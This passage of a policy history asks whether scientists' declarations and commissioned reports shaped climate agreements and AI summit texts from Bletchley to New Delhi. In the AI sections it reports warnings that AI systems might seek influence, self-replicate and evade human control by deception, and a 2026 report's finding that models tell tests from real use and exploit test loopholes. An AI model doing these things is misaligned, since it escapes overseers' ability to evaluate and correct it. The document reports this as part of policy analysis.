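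The declaration could not have been the original source of these figures, because governments in the Kyoto track had already recognised them at a meeting in Vienna in August. The UNFCCC published the conclusions of that meeting more than three months before the declaration. An earlier draft from that track also included the emissions peak and the 25–40% range (UNFCCC, 2007).

The baseline years also suggest that the drafters did not copy the declaration. The scientists measured the 2050 cut from 1990, while the drafts used 2000, as the IPCC had. The most ambitious category in the IPCC's *Stabilization scenarios* requires carbon dioxide emissions to be 50% to 85% below the 2000 level by 2050.

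Scientists may even have taken the shared phrase about the peak from governments. In the IPCC's most ambitious category, carbon dioxide emissions peak by 2015, whereas a peak 10 to 15 years after Bali would have come between 2017 and 2022. The declaration therefore has the looser deadline that governments had been using since at least August, not the one in the IPCC's table.

### The 25–40% range

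The most disputed figure at Bali, the 25–40% cut for industrialised countries by 2020, wasn't in the declaration. It came from a box in the IPCC's fourth assessment. To produce it, the IPCC's authors collected studies that divide the world's permitted emissions among regions under different rules, such as gradually equalising emissions per person. For each target concentration, they reported the range of cuts that the studies implied for industrialised countries in 2020:

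| Target concentration | Cut below 1990 levels by 2020 |
|---|---|
| 450 ppm | 25–40% |
| 550 ppm | 10–30% |
| 650 ppm | 0–25% |

The IPCC's *Implications of regime stringency* (2007) left out extreme cases in which one group of countries makes all the cuts, and warned that the ranges did not imply political feasibility. The surrounding text combined the first two targets and gave a range of 10–40%. Anyone who quoted 25–40% had therefore already chosen the 450 ppm target, a choice the IPCC had not made for governments.

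This was close to the American objection. The United States, Canada, Japan and Russia argued that the range was too prescriptive and prejudged the negotiations, while the EU and developing countries wanted to keep it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–15 December 2007* (2007). China had asked for the same range in the opening debate, according to Third World Network's *Bali News Updates and Climate Briefings* (2008). The range would not have bound China, which had no target because it was a developing country.

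The figures then disappeared in stages. The draft of 13 December, UNFCCC's *Draft decision -/CP.13* (2007), still included all three, but it now described the 25–40% range as something that Kyoto members were "considering". Dialogue Earth's *Draft climate text drops key 2020 goal* reported that the Indonesian hosts' version the next day omitted the range and kept the other two. Negotiators worked through that night and replaced the remaining figures with a footnote, which the Los Angeles Times described as pointing to a broader range of options.

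In the UNFCCC's *Bali Action Plan*, the footnote after the word "urgency" cites two pages of the technical summary of the IPCC's report on cutting emissions, and page 776 of the report's main text, which has the box with the 25–40% range. Governments referred readers to the figures without agreeing to them. They cited the IPCC but did not mention the scientists' declaration.

On the same day, the Kyoto track adopted all three figures, with only Canada and Russia opposed in the closing session. Both groups met at the same conference and had the same assessment and declaration, so the scientists' work cannot explain why one kept the numbers and the other deleted them. The obvious difference is that the United States could block a decision in the other group but not in the Kyoto track. The Kyoto track's text was also only a guide for further talks, so accepting the numbers committed its members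 to less.

Those talks ended in Doha in 2012, when the remaining members promised to cut emissions by an average of 18% below 1990 levels by 2020. Japan, Russia and Canada took no new targets. The range still influenced some governments. The EU, for example, adopted it as its position at the 2008 conference in Poznań, according to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency.

The declaration's own demands had less effect. Delegates discussed a reference to the 2°C limit on 10 December (Earth Negotiations Bulletin), but neither the draft of 13 December nor the final text contains one. The demand for concentrations "well below" 450 ppm went further than the IPCC's most ambitious category, which covers 445 to 490 ppm. Small island states complained at Bali that nobody had analysed scenarios below 450 ppm, and the Kyoto track's conclusions mention the complaint but contain no lower target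 (UNFCCC). The declaration may have helped draw press attention to the talks, but no wording in either outcome can be traced to it.

### Where 2°C and 1.5°C came from

The IPCC describes what would happen at different temperatures but has never recommended a limit on warming, leaving that choice to governments. EU environment ministers chose 2°C in 1996, partly on the basis of the IPCC's second assessment. The Bali signatories acknowledged that the EU and several other countries had already adopted the 2°C limit.

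At Bali, Micronesia, speaking for the small island states, called a warming limit of 2 to 2.4°C "far too high", according to Third World Network. By the 2009 Copenhagen conference, the island states were asking for less than 1.5°C. The Copenhagen Accord used 2°C but included a review by 2015 that would consider 1.5°C. In Cancún in 2010, all governments except Bolivia accepted 2°C and a similar review.

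As part of that review, governments held a series of meetings between 2013 and 2015, called the Structured Expert Dialogue, where delegates could question IPCC authors and other specialists directly. One of its two leaders, the Swiss ecologist Andreas Fischlin, had signed the Bali declaration. The organisers concluded in their May 2015 report that governments should not treat 2°C as a safe level of warming. They described it as an upper limit, or "defence line", and advised pushing the line as low as possible, although they conceded that the science on 1.5°C was less robust.

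The temperature goal that governments adopted in Paris that December is close to the dialogue's advice, but the 1.5°C figure had already been in governments' texts since 2009. Small island states had been the main advocates of the review that produced the dialogue. Without their campaign, governments would probably not have asked scientists to assess 1.5°C.

The dialogue probably had some effect. More than 100 countries came to support the lower limit, and a finding that 2°C was unsafe made it harder to dismiss the islands' demand as special pleading. But the text would have changed more without the islands' campaign than without the dialogue. Governments also settled on 1.5°C before they had a full assessment of it. In Paris they asked the IPCC for a report on the effects of that much warming, which arrived three years later.

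The Earth Statement was the most prominent open declaration before the Paris summit. The Earth League, a group of 17 leading climate and sustainability researchers, issued it in April 2015. They asked governments to keep warming below 2°C, and as far below as possible. The Paris Agreement's temperature goal went slightly further, because it includes 1.5°C.

Governments did less on emissions. The scientists wanted total future carbon dioxide emissions to stay well below 1,000 billion tonnes, and a zero-carbon society by 2050 or shortly afterwards. The agreement has no such budget, and aims for a balance between emissions and removals in "the second half of this century". Options for a zero-emissions goal were already in the negotiating text of February 2015, two months before the declaration, so even this partial match is weak evidence of influence.

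### Katowice and Glasgow

The IPCC finished its report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018, after member governments had approved the summary. Two months later they met in Katowice, Poland, where most delegations wanted the conference to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it, and the session ended without agreed wording. IIED's *The critical role of science in guiding UN climate negotiations* describes the reception as "particularly contentious". In the final decision, governments welcomed the report's "timely completion", which did not commit them to its findings.

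Delegates had a milder version of this argument at Bali, where they spent more than 20 hours on how to respond to the fourth assessment. Some wanted only to take note of it, but governments eventually recognised it as the most authoritative assessment of climate change (Earth Negotiations Bulletin). Katowice shows that a government can approve a scientific summary and still resist it in negotiations, where its wording could be used to demand emissions cuts.

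Nevertheless, governments later used the report's main number in an outcome text. The IPCC had found that limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030, and to net zero around 2050. In the Glasgow Climate Pact of November 2021, governments recognised that the 1.5°C limit requires a 45% cut by 2030 from the 2010 level. This is the clearest use of a scientific figure in the climate texts discussed here, because both the percentage and the baseline year match.

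All four countries that had objected at Katowice accepted the pact, although the United States had changed presidents by then. Governments accepted the science without making commitments to match it, and they noted in the same text that their current pledges would leave greenhouse gas emissions 13.7% above the 2010 level in 2030.

The open letter at Glasgow came too late to contribute much. More than 200 scientists signed it on 11 November, a day before the conference was due to close and a day after the release of a draft that mentioned fossil fuels. The letter called for "immediate, strong, rapid, sustained and large-scale actions" to keep warming well below 2°C and pursue 1.5°C, according to Inside Climate News' *In a Stark Letter, and In Person, Researchers Urge World Leaders* (2021). Governments had already agreed to those limits in Paris.

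Joeri Rogelj, one of the signatories, hoped that the letter would encourage "scientifically robust action" and thought the draft already acknowledged the science well. It was unclear whether the passages on fossil fuels would survive, but they did in weaker form. An earlier draft had called for a phase-out of coal, and on the last day India, with China's support, had it changed to a "phasedown" of coal power. The letter may have strengthened the position of delegates defending the text, but there is no sign that it changed any of the wording.

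Scientists tried again at the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, where Carlos Nobre, Johan Rockström and others publicly criticised a late draft that left out fossil fuels. More than 80 countries had supported a road map for moving away from them, but oil producers and others opposed it, and governments adopted a text that does not mention fossil fuels.

### The Emissions Gap Reports

UNEP has published the Emissions Gap Report for these conferences every year since 2010, usually a few weeks before governments meet. The Emissions Gap Report estimates global emissions in a future year if countries keep their pledges, then subtracts the level consistent with limiting warming to 2°C or 1.5°C to find the gap. The Paris Agreement made this calculation useful because it lets each country choose its own pledge and has no formula for checking whether the pledges together are enough to meet its temperature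 goals.

Alcamo, Olhoff and Höhne tried to measure the reports' influence in *Impact of scientific research on the international climate regime* (2025). They relied mainly on UNEP's surveys of national delegates at the conferences from 2016 to 2023, except 2020. Depending on the year, 50% to 85% of respondents said the report was used during negotiations. The share who said it was used to prepare their country's pledge rose from 26% in 2016 to 72% in 2021, then fell to 63% in 2023.

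These percentages come from small surveys, the largest with 82 respondents and the smallest, in 2023, with 12. No whole number out of 12 gives 63%, so fewer than 12 people must have answered that question (5 out of 8 would fit). Delegates who used the report were also probably more willing to fill in a survey about it.

Delegates may also judge their own process generously. Dannenberg, Zitzelsberger and Tavoni (2017), in *Climate negotiators' and scientists' assessments of the climate negotiations*, surveyed 656 negotiators and IPCC experts from more than 130 countries in the months before Paris. Each additional conference leading to the Kyoto Protocol that respondents had attended as national delegates made them about nine percentage points more likely to view the protocol favourably. Experience had no such effect on most questions with a checkable answer, and more experienced respondents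 were more doubtful that the pledges would be enough to limit warming to 2°C. Dannenberg and colleagues suggest that people who took part may be inclined to see the results as successes, and that disillusioned delegates stop attending. Both effects would tend to raise delegates' ratings of a report's usefulness.

Alcamo and colleagues also note that Gambia cited the reports in a 2012 speech on behalf of the least developed countries, and that France, Australia and Britain have since used the findings in policy statements. This shows that the reports reached the delegations, but not that any delegation changed its position. The reports may have done more to establish the idea of checking the pledges together, because they were already available when governments agreed in Paris to take stock every five years.

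Alcamo and colleagues say that without a counterfactual they can't tell whether the UNEP reports have narrowed the emissions gap. The gap "remains wide", and by some estimates it has grown. UNEP has published a report before every conference since 2010, so no conference since then can serve as a comparison.

They also identify a compromise in the reports, which give a single global number without recommending what each country should do to close the gap. This has kept the reports acceptable to governments, but it also lets each government blame the others.

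## Did the 2023 warnings about AI shape the Bletchley Declaration?

On 1 November 2023, at the first intergovernmental summit on AI safety, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. Scientists and company heads had issued three public warnings about AI since March. The evidence that these warnings helped bring about the summit is mixed, and there is very little evidence that the last one changed the declaration's text.

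### Three warnings

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technologists asked AI companies to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the scientists' 2017 letter on nuclear weapons, organised this "pause letter". According to Time, tens of thousands of people eventually signed it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. They also wanted governments to set up AI regulators, require certification and make companies liable for harm, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. In a white paper that month, the British government instead promised a "pro-innovation" approach and called specific rules for the large models behind chatbots premature.

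On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported more than 350 signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both Turing Award winners, computing's highest honour. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

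The third warning was *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a short paper that Bengio, Hinton and 22 colleagues released on 24 October. It made detailed demands of governments and companies. Several leading Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, were among the 24 authors. Time first called it an open letter and then corrected this to a paper, but it was still a public declaration.

The table puts the three warnings in order with the British government's decisions.

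| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Pause letter |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | Extinction statement |
| 7 June | Britain announces the summit |
| 16 October | Date on a draft of the declaration, which the press reports on 19 October |
| 24 October | Paper by Bengio, Hinton and 22 others |
| 25 October | Officials' target for settling the declaration's wording |
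| 26 October | Sunak's speech on AI |
| 1 November | Governments agree on the Bletchley Declaration |

### Did the May statement lead to the summit?

Britain announced the summit eight days after the extinction statement. The government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited the previous week's warning from dozens of experts that AI could endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. The same day, Sanchez-Graells (2023) wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* that claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. According to LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023), Sunak told Sky News that he had been bringing AI companies together because the technology's creators had compared its risks to those of nuclear war and pandemics.

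Sunak was already discussing AI risks with company leaders before the statement came out, which is a problem for this account. He met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street on 24 May, six days earlier. In their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the four reported discussing risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and Sunak described Britain as well placed to lead the international discussion.

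The joint statement does not mention a summit, but two later accounts of the meeting do. Time's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that Sunak invited the three men to a summit Britain was already planning. Ritchie and colleagues write that the company heads argued that Britain could lead one. The accounts differ on who raised the idea, and both were written months later. But if either is right, the idea could not have come from the public release of the statement on 30 May.

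The Time account also makes the statement's influence harder to judge. Sunak reportedly asked the company heads why they had signed a statement that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war, but it had not yet been published. Either he had heard about it privately or Time's sources merged two conversations. If he had heard about it, the statement may have influenced him before its publication, because he was talking to people who had signed it. But company heads who were worried enough to sign could have told him the same thing without a statement. Hassabis also briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026).

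The warning's publication doesn't explain the announcement's date very well either. On 30 May Sunak said he had raised AI with other leaders at the recent G7 summit in Japan and would raise it with President Biden in Washington the following week, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. His government announced the summit during that trip. The press release included prepared comments from Hassabis, Amodei and executives at Microsoft and Palantir, so officials had probably been working on it for some days.

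Officials named other influences in the same press release, including the G7 leaders' shared approach, recent talks at the OECD, and a British AI industry worth £3.7 billion a year. They also said that leaving the EU allowed Britain to act faster. A British summit had been proposed before any of the 2023 warnings, in 2018, when a House of Lords committee suggested that Britain host a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. Sunak also had political reasons to hold one. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill (2023) suggested that Sunak, with perhaps less than a year left in office, might have seen AI as his best chance of a legacy, though Gill also thought he sincerely believed the subject mattered.

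Dragos Tudorache, who was helping to lead the European Parliament's work on its AI law, said that Sunak began warning about AI in earnest only after the pause letter in March. *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (ITPro Today, 2023) reports his remark but links the summit's announcement to the May statement. Hinton had also left Google in May to speak freely about AI's dangers. Sunak heard several warnings that spring, and we can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

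American and European officials also had access to the May statement but responded differently. In October the White House issued an executive order that focused on bias, jobs and national security, while the EU continued work on a broad AI law it had begun about five years earlier. Britain had a prime minister who was close to the technology industry and wanted an international role after Brexit. These conditions help explain why the warnings led to a summit in Britain rather than elsewhere.

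The May statement therefore probably did not give Sunak the idea of a summit. It more likely helped him justify one and helped make extreme risks its theme. Sunak (2023) was still using the statement on 26 October, when he quoted its one sentence in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* and argued that leaders must take such risks seriously when so many of the biggest developers warn of them. Quoting it in public is only weak evidence that it had persuaded him.

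The statement did not change British regulation. The day after its release, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) described the government's approach as "keenly light touch". Five months later, in the speech that quoted the statement, Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

### Why the October paper came too late

The October paper came out on 24 October, but a draft of the declaration dated 16 October already warned of "significant, even catastrophic, harm". Journalists obtained the draft, and Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported its wording on 19 October in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. Officials hoped to settle the final text by 25 October, the day after the paper came out.

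The October paper fails the hoop test for the word "catastrophic" because it came out after the draft, although its authors may have spoken to officials privately before it was published. The May statement passes, since it came out months before the draft. But the declaration includes neither of the statement's distinctive elements, the word "extinction" and the comparison with nuclear war. "Catastrophic" was a common word in discussions of AI risk by then, and the October paper cites an earlier overview that uses it in its title.

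Governments still changed the text after 16 October. The next table compares passages that Milligan and Deutsch quoted with the final version, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

| Subject | Draft, 16 October | Declaration, 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
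| What causes it | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| How to assess models | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |
| General principle | AI "must be" safe | AI "should be" safe |

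Apart from the change from "significant" to "serious", these edits weakened the text. The third row is the most informative. Bengio and colleagues warned that AI systems might win people's trust, acquire money and influence decision-makers to advance undesirable goals, and might copy themselves across global networks to avoid human intervention. The British draft already contained a short version of this idea before the paper appeared, so the paper cannot have been its source. Governments removed the passage sometime between 16 October and 1 November, which left the final text further from the paper than the draft was. Journalists quoted only parts of the draft, however, so governments may have strengthened other passages.

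### What the scientists demanded

The demands in the October paper are far more specific than those in either earlier warning. Most concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The table lists the main demands beside the closest passages in the declaration.

| Demand in the paper | Closest passage in the declaration |
|---|---|
| Companies and public funders spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use | Support for an international network of research on frontier AI safety, with no amount |
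| Legal liability for harms that developers could foresee and prevent | Developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety; nothing on liability |
| National and international safety standards that depend on what a model can do | Cooperation, "where appropriate", on common principles and codes of conduct |
| Registration of models, reporting of incidents, protection for whistleblowers | "Increased transparency" by companies |
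| Access for regulators to test models before release | Developers should ensure safety through testing and evaluation; no right of access |
| Readiness to license or pause the development of exceptionally capable models | A "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation |
| Companies name in advance the safety measures they will take if a model shows specific dangerous capabilities | Encouragement to be open about plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate" harmful capabilities |

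Bengio and colleagues wanted safety to receive a third of research budgets, comparable to the funding for making AI more capable. That figure is unusual, so its appearance in the declaration would have been good evidence that governments had used the paper. The declaration includes no figure, and governments wrote only that they would support research and develop "relevant public sector capability", words that were already in the October draft.

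The paper's proposal on liability was fairly modest, because companies would answer only for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Governments instead chose the word "responsibility", which carries no legal penalty. They encouraged companies to be accountable for their safety plans, but did not mention the harms those plans might fail to prevent.

The standards clause comes closer to the paper, but it commits governments to very little. They "note the relevance" of cooperating on codes of conduct, which is weaker than agreeing to write any. The declaration uses the qualifiers "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" five times.

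The closest match is in the last row, but the paper again came too late to have influenced the wording. The October draft already contained almost the same clause on measuring and mitigating capabilities, with "dangerous" where the final text has "harmful".

Even if the declaration had matched the paper's recommendations more closely, it would have been hard to credit the paper. Time reported that the recommendations did not "break new ground" and closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts that May, so officials could have found most of them elsewhere.

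Russell, who co-wrote the paper, told Time that it differed from earlier letters because governments now accepted that the risks were real and were asking what to do. The paper offered an answer. But when it came out on 24 October, the British government had already been drafting its own answer for weeks, and Sunak did not mention the paper in his speech two days later. Bengio described a broader aim of helping policymakers, the media and the public understand the risks. The declaration can't show whether the paper achieved that.

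### What the summit produced

The summit still produced a declaration that both China and the United States endorsed. Ritchie and colleagues describe it as the first joint commitment by all the leading AI nations to address global risks from AI. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, judged the announcements as a whole to be near the upper end of what had looked plausible two weeks earlier.

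Most of the commitments that could be checked were made outside the declaration. On 2 November a smaller group of governments and, by Time's count, nine AI companies agreed that governments should be able to test new models before release. This resembles the paper's demand for access before deployment, but this idea also predated the paper. According to Time's account of the Downing Street meeting, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei promised Sunak in May that he would get early access to their models, and he announced the promise in June.

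The extinction statement may have helped Sunak get access for safety testing. He reportedly asked for it at the same meeting where he questioned the three men about signing the statement, and someone who has just warned that AI could cause human extinction would find it awkward to refuse a safety test. However, there is no testimony that any of them agreed for this reason, and companies benefit from friendly relations with governments anyway.

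The promise was vague. When British officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, the companies refused and the officials dropped the request. By January 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute, which Sunak had announced in his October speech, had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their release. It often did not publish the results or reveal whether companies had acted on them, so outsiders could not check whether the tests had made any model safer.

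Governments also agreed to hold further summits in South Korea and France, and to support a report on the state of the science, chaired by Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. Britain had proposed the report in a document that accompanied the October draft, and Sunak said that its expert panel should take inspiration from the IPCC. So the October paper did not prompt the report. But Bengio, one of the paper's two lead authors, gained a formal role in advising governments, which is a different kind of access from signing a public letter.

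Some of the paper's demands came up in the discussions. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists eight "more ambitious" subjects for later summits. Several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis, and there was agreement on the need for common international safety standards. Others suggested that governments might require proof that some models were safe before anyone could deploy them. The UK wrote this summary as chair of the summit, so it shows which ideas were raised, but the other governments had not negotiated its text or promised to carry out those ideas.

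At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies partly met the October paper's demand for commitments in advance. They promised to write and follow frameworks for keeping the risks of their frontier models tolerable. Ritchie and colleagues trace the idea to frameworks that three companies, including Anthropic, had already adopted, so the October paper was at most one of several sources.

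### Was the focus too narrow?

Critics said the summit focused on extreme risks that might never arise. Kuszynski (2023), in *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism*, complained that the organisers had set aside real-world concerns. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told ITPro Today that AI was already causing problems and called for democratic regulation and independent oversight. Some researchers and campaigners suspected that Sunak was trying to please technology companies, because talk of a distant superintelligence could distract from laws that would affect the companies immediately.

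In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin argued that too much emphasis on human extinction could divert governments' attention from other AI risks. Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit's first day, recalled that governments had once emphasised the danger of a "Cyber 9/11". In good faith, they diverted effort to a threat that proved close to non-existent and paid less attention to the software flaws behind everyday theft and disruption. Martin considered the risk of extinction probably remote and wanted officials to treat disinformation, biased public services and more powerful cyberattacks as separate problems with separate remedies.

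"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", the October paper, had already answered part of this criticism. It argued that addressing present harms and preparing for new ones was "not a question of either/or", because the two often have similar mechanisms and solutions. For example, governments that require companies to report incidents would learn about both biased systems and dangerous ones. According to the chair's summary, summit participants likewise said that work on frontier risks was "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms.

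Governments mentioned present harms in the declaration. They listed fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content and called all of these issues "critically important", but they set out an agenda only for frontier risks. Martin objects that officials have limited time and money and may in practice neglect either present harms or frontier risks. The reply that governments can address both does not fully answer this objection.

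Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, offered a better defence. He told ITPro Today that Sunak had chosen existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums, such as the G7, which published a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies two days before the summit. If each forum takes a different problem, a narrow summit doesn't necessarily mean that governments as a whole are neglecting the other problems. Hassabis added that it would be a mistake to wait until human-level AI is imminent before discussing its dangers.

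Martin also defended the summit, despite disliking its emphasis. In Martin's view, the alternative was no meeting at all, and the people who built the internet had never held such a conversation about security.

White's defence is weaker for Britain itself, because its government was declining to regulate either kind of risk. Tudorache said it made no sense to see a substantial risk from AI and then "do nothing about it". Schaake wanted binding rules for the harms AI was already causing, and Bengio and colleagues wanted them for future systems as well, but neither got them at Bletchley.

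## Do reports that governments commission do more than open letters at AI summits?

The three public warnings of 2023 had little apparent influence on the Bletchley Declaration. But governments at the Bletchley summit agreed to support a report on the state of the science, which gave scientists a regular task. Since then, experts have delivered a commissioned assessment shortly before each of four large meetings: summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and a UN dialogue in Geneva.

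### How Bletchley set up the report

In the chair's statement announcing the *“State of the Science” Report* (2023), the UK government described the report as "international, independent and inclusive". Its remit was to summarise existing research without recommending policies.

Ninety-six experts worked on the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Some of them, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, had also written the October 2023 paper. Others were more sceptical of the focus on extreme risks. The senior advisers included Marietje Schaake, who had criticised the Bletchley summit for neglecting present harms, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed drafts. Britain's AI Safety Institute and Mila, a research institute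 in Montreal, ran the secretariat.

Thirty governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a member of an advisory panel. China nominated a researcher from its Academy of Sciences. Other members were serving officials, such as the American nominee, who worked at the Commerce Department, and the French nominee, who coordinated national AI policy. The panel commented on drafts, but the writers decided what to publish, and Bengio had final responsibility. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line.

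The drawback of the report's independence is that no government has agreed to any of its text, so a minister can praise it at a summit and reject its findings in the negotiations.

Avoiding policy recommendations helps keep such a varied group together. The experts wrote that they still disagreed on major and minor questions about AI's capabilities and risks, and they would probably have disagreed more about regulation. But the report makes no demands that governments could adopt, so a historian has to look for its influence in later uses of its findings, categories or wording.

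### Lead times

| Meeting | Assessment | Released | Days before the meeting | Outcome text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Interim International AI Safety Report | 17 May 2024 | 4 | Leaders' declaration and ministerial statement |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | First full report | 29 January 2025 | 12 | Statement that the US and UK did not sign |
| New Delhi, 16–20 February 2026 | Second report | 3 February 2026 | 13 | Declaration that the US, UK and China all endorsed |
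| Geneva, 6–7 July 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | 5 | Co-chairs' summary, not negotiated |

An open letter published this close to a summit would fail the hoop test for most of the outcome text. The test is harder to apply to commissioned reports, because governments' nominees read drafts before the public does. The first full report was finished on 5 December 2024, more than nine weeks before the Paris summit. An official on the advisory panel could have passed the report's findings to the people drafting the summit text.

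The early finish also had a disadvantage. Before the report was published, OpenAI released results showing that its new model, o3, beat many human experts on some tests. Bengio had to add a note telling readers that AI had improved since the report was written.

### Seoul: a welcome for the report

The Seoul summit produced three government texts, collected in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ten countries and the EU agreed on a leaders' declaration and an annex on AI safety science. The next day, 27 countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and nominated an adviser for the report, but did not join the ministers' statement.

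Ministers welcomed the interim report and its aim of building a shared understanding of the science, but they did not attribute any finding to it. They did recognise that AI could pose severe risks by helping people make chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission. The risk of evading oversight is notable because governments at Bletchley had removed a warning that AI systems might seek influence and reduce human control.

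The interim report discussed both dangers, so it may have helped make the passage acceptable. But the October 2023 paper had also warned of AI systems copying themselves, and government institutes and companies were already testing models for this ability, so the passage could have come from any of these sources.

On 20 May, a day before the summit opened, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. In this revision of their October paper, they still demanded a third of research budgets and asked governments to require risk assessments and adopt policies that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities.

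The closest match is in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies announced at the summit. The companies promised to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The *Science* paper appeared too late to be a source for the commitments, and the October version was at most one of several sources. The commitments were voluntary, whereas the scientists had asked for laws. Leaders of the participating governments did no more than "note" the commitments.

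In the text the UK government published, they also recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop frontier AI, a phrase close to one in the Bletchley Declaration.

The commitments can at least be checked. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The ministers at Seoul also promised to work on shared risk thresholds before the next summit, in France.

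### Paris: no mention

In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement in Paris on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that did not include the thresholds. Its priorities included wider access, open models, jobs and energy use. The countries commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but they did not cite the International AI Safety Report or adopt any of its findings. They reaffirmed their support for a UN scientific panel on AI, which did not yet exist.

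Before the summit, the French minister Clara Chappaz and the British minister Peter Kyle wrote in a joint foreword that the report laid the foundation for important discussions there. The summit text left the report out, even though the host had sponsored it.

The overlap in subjects between the 2025 report and the Paris statement is very weak evidence that the report influenced the statement. The report had chapters on jobs, the environment, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research, and the statement touches on all four. But France had chosen its themes for the summit in 2024, before the full report came out, and these subjects were common in debates about AI.

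Britain and the United States refused to sign for different reasons. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The report Britain had commissioned covers cyberattacks and biological weapons at length, so Britain was in effect complaining that the statement left out much of the report's subject matter. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. More evidence of the risks would probably not have changed his position.

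### New Delhi: a place on the programme

Britain's AI minister promised that India would "showcase" the second report at its summit. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) records an hour-long session there on 20 February, at which Bengio discussed the report with a group including Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and the head of Britain's AI Security Institute.

About 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, which focuses on spreading AI's benefits through wider access to computing power, training for workers and the use of AI in science. On safety, governments stressed voluntary measures by industry and a shared collection of technical tools. The declaration does not appear to cite the report or adopt any of its findings.

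Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities might go unnoticed before release. This finding is a reason to doubt that voluntary testing is enough. Governments could have acknowledged the problem without promising regulation, but they did not.

The writers may have made the report less useful to India, the summit's host. For the second edition, they narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the new UN panel, and dropped the chapter on the research gap between rich and poor countries, the subject closest to India's theme. India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used his foreword to connect safety with inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. Cash and colleagues would describe the narrower scope as a trade-off in relevance,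 since it may have made the report more useful to safety institutes.

### The UN panel

The UN panel has a broader mandate. In August 2025, the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution that set up the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*. The panel's 40 members, chosen by the UN from more than 2,600 candidates, come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

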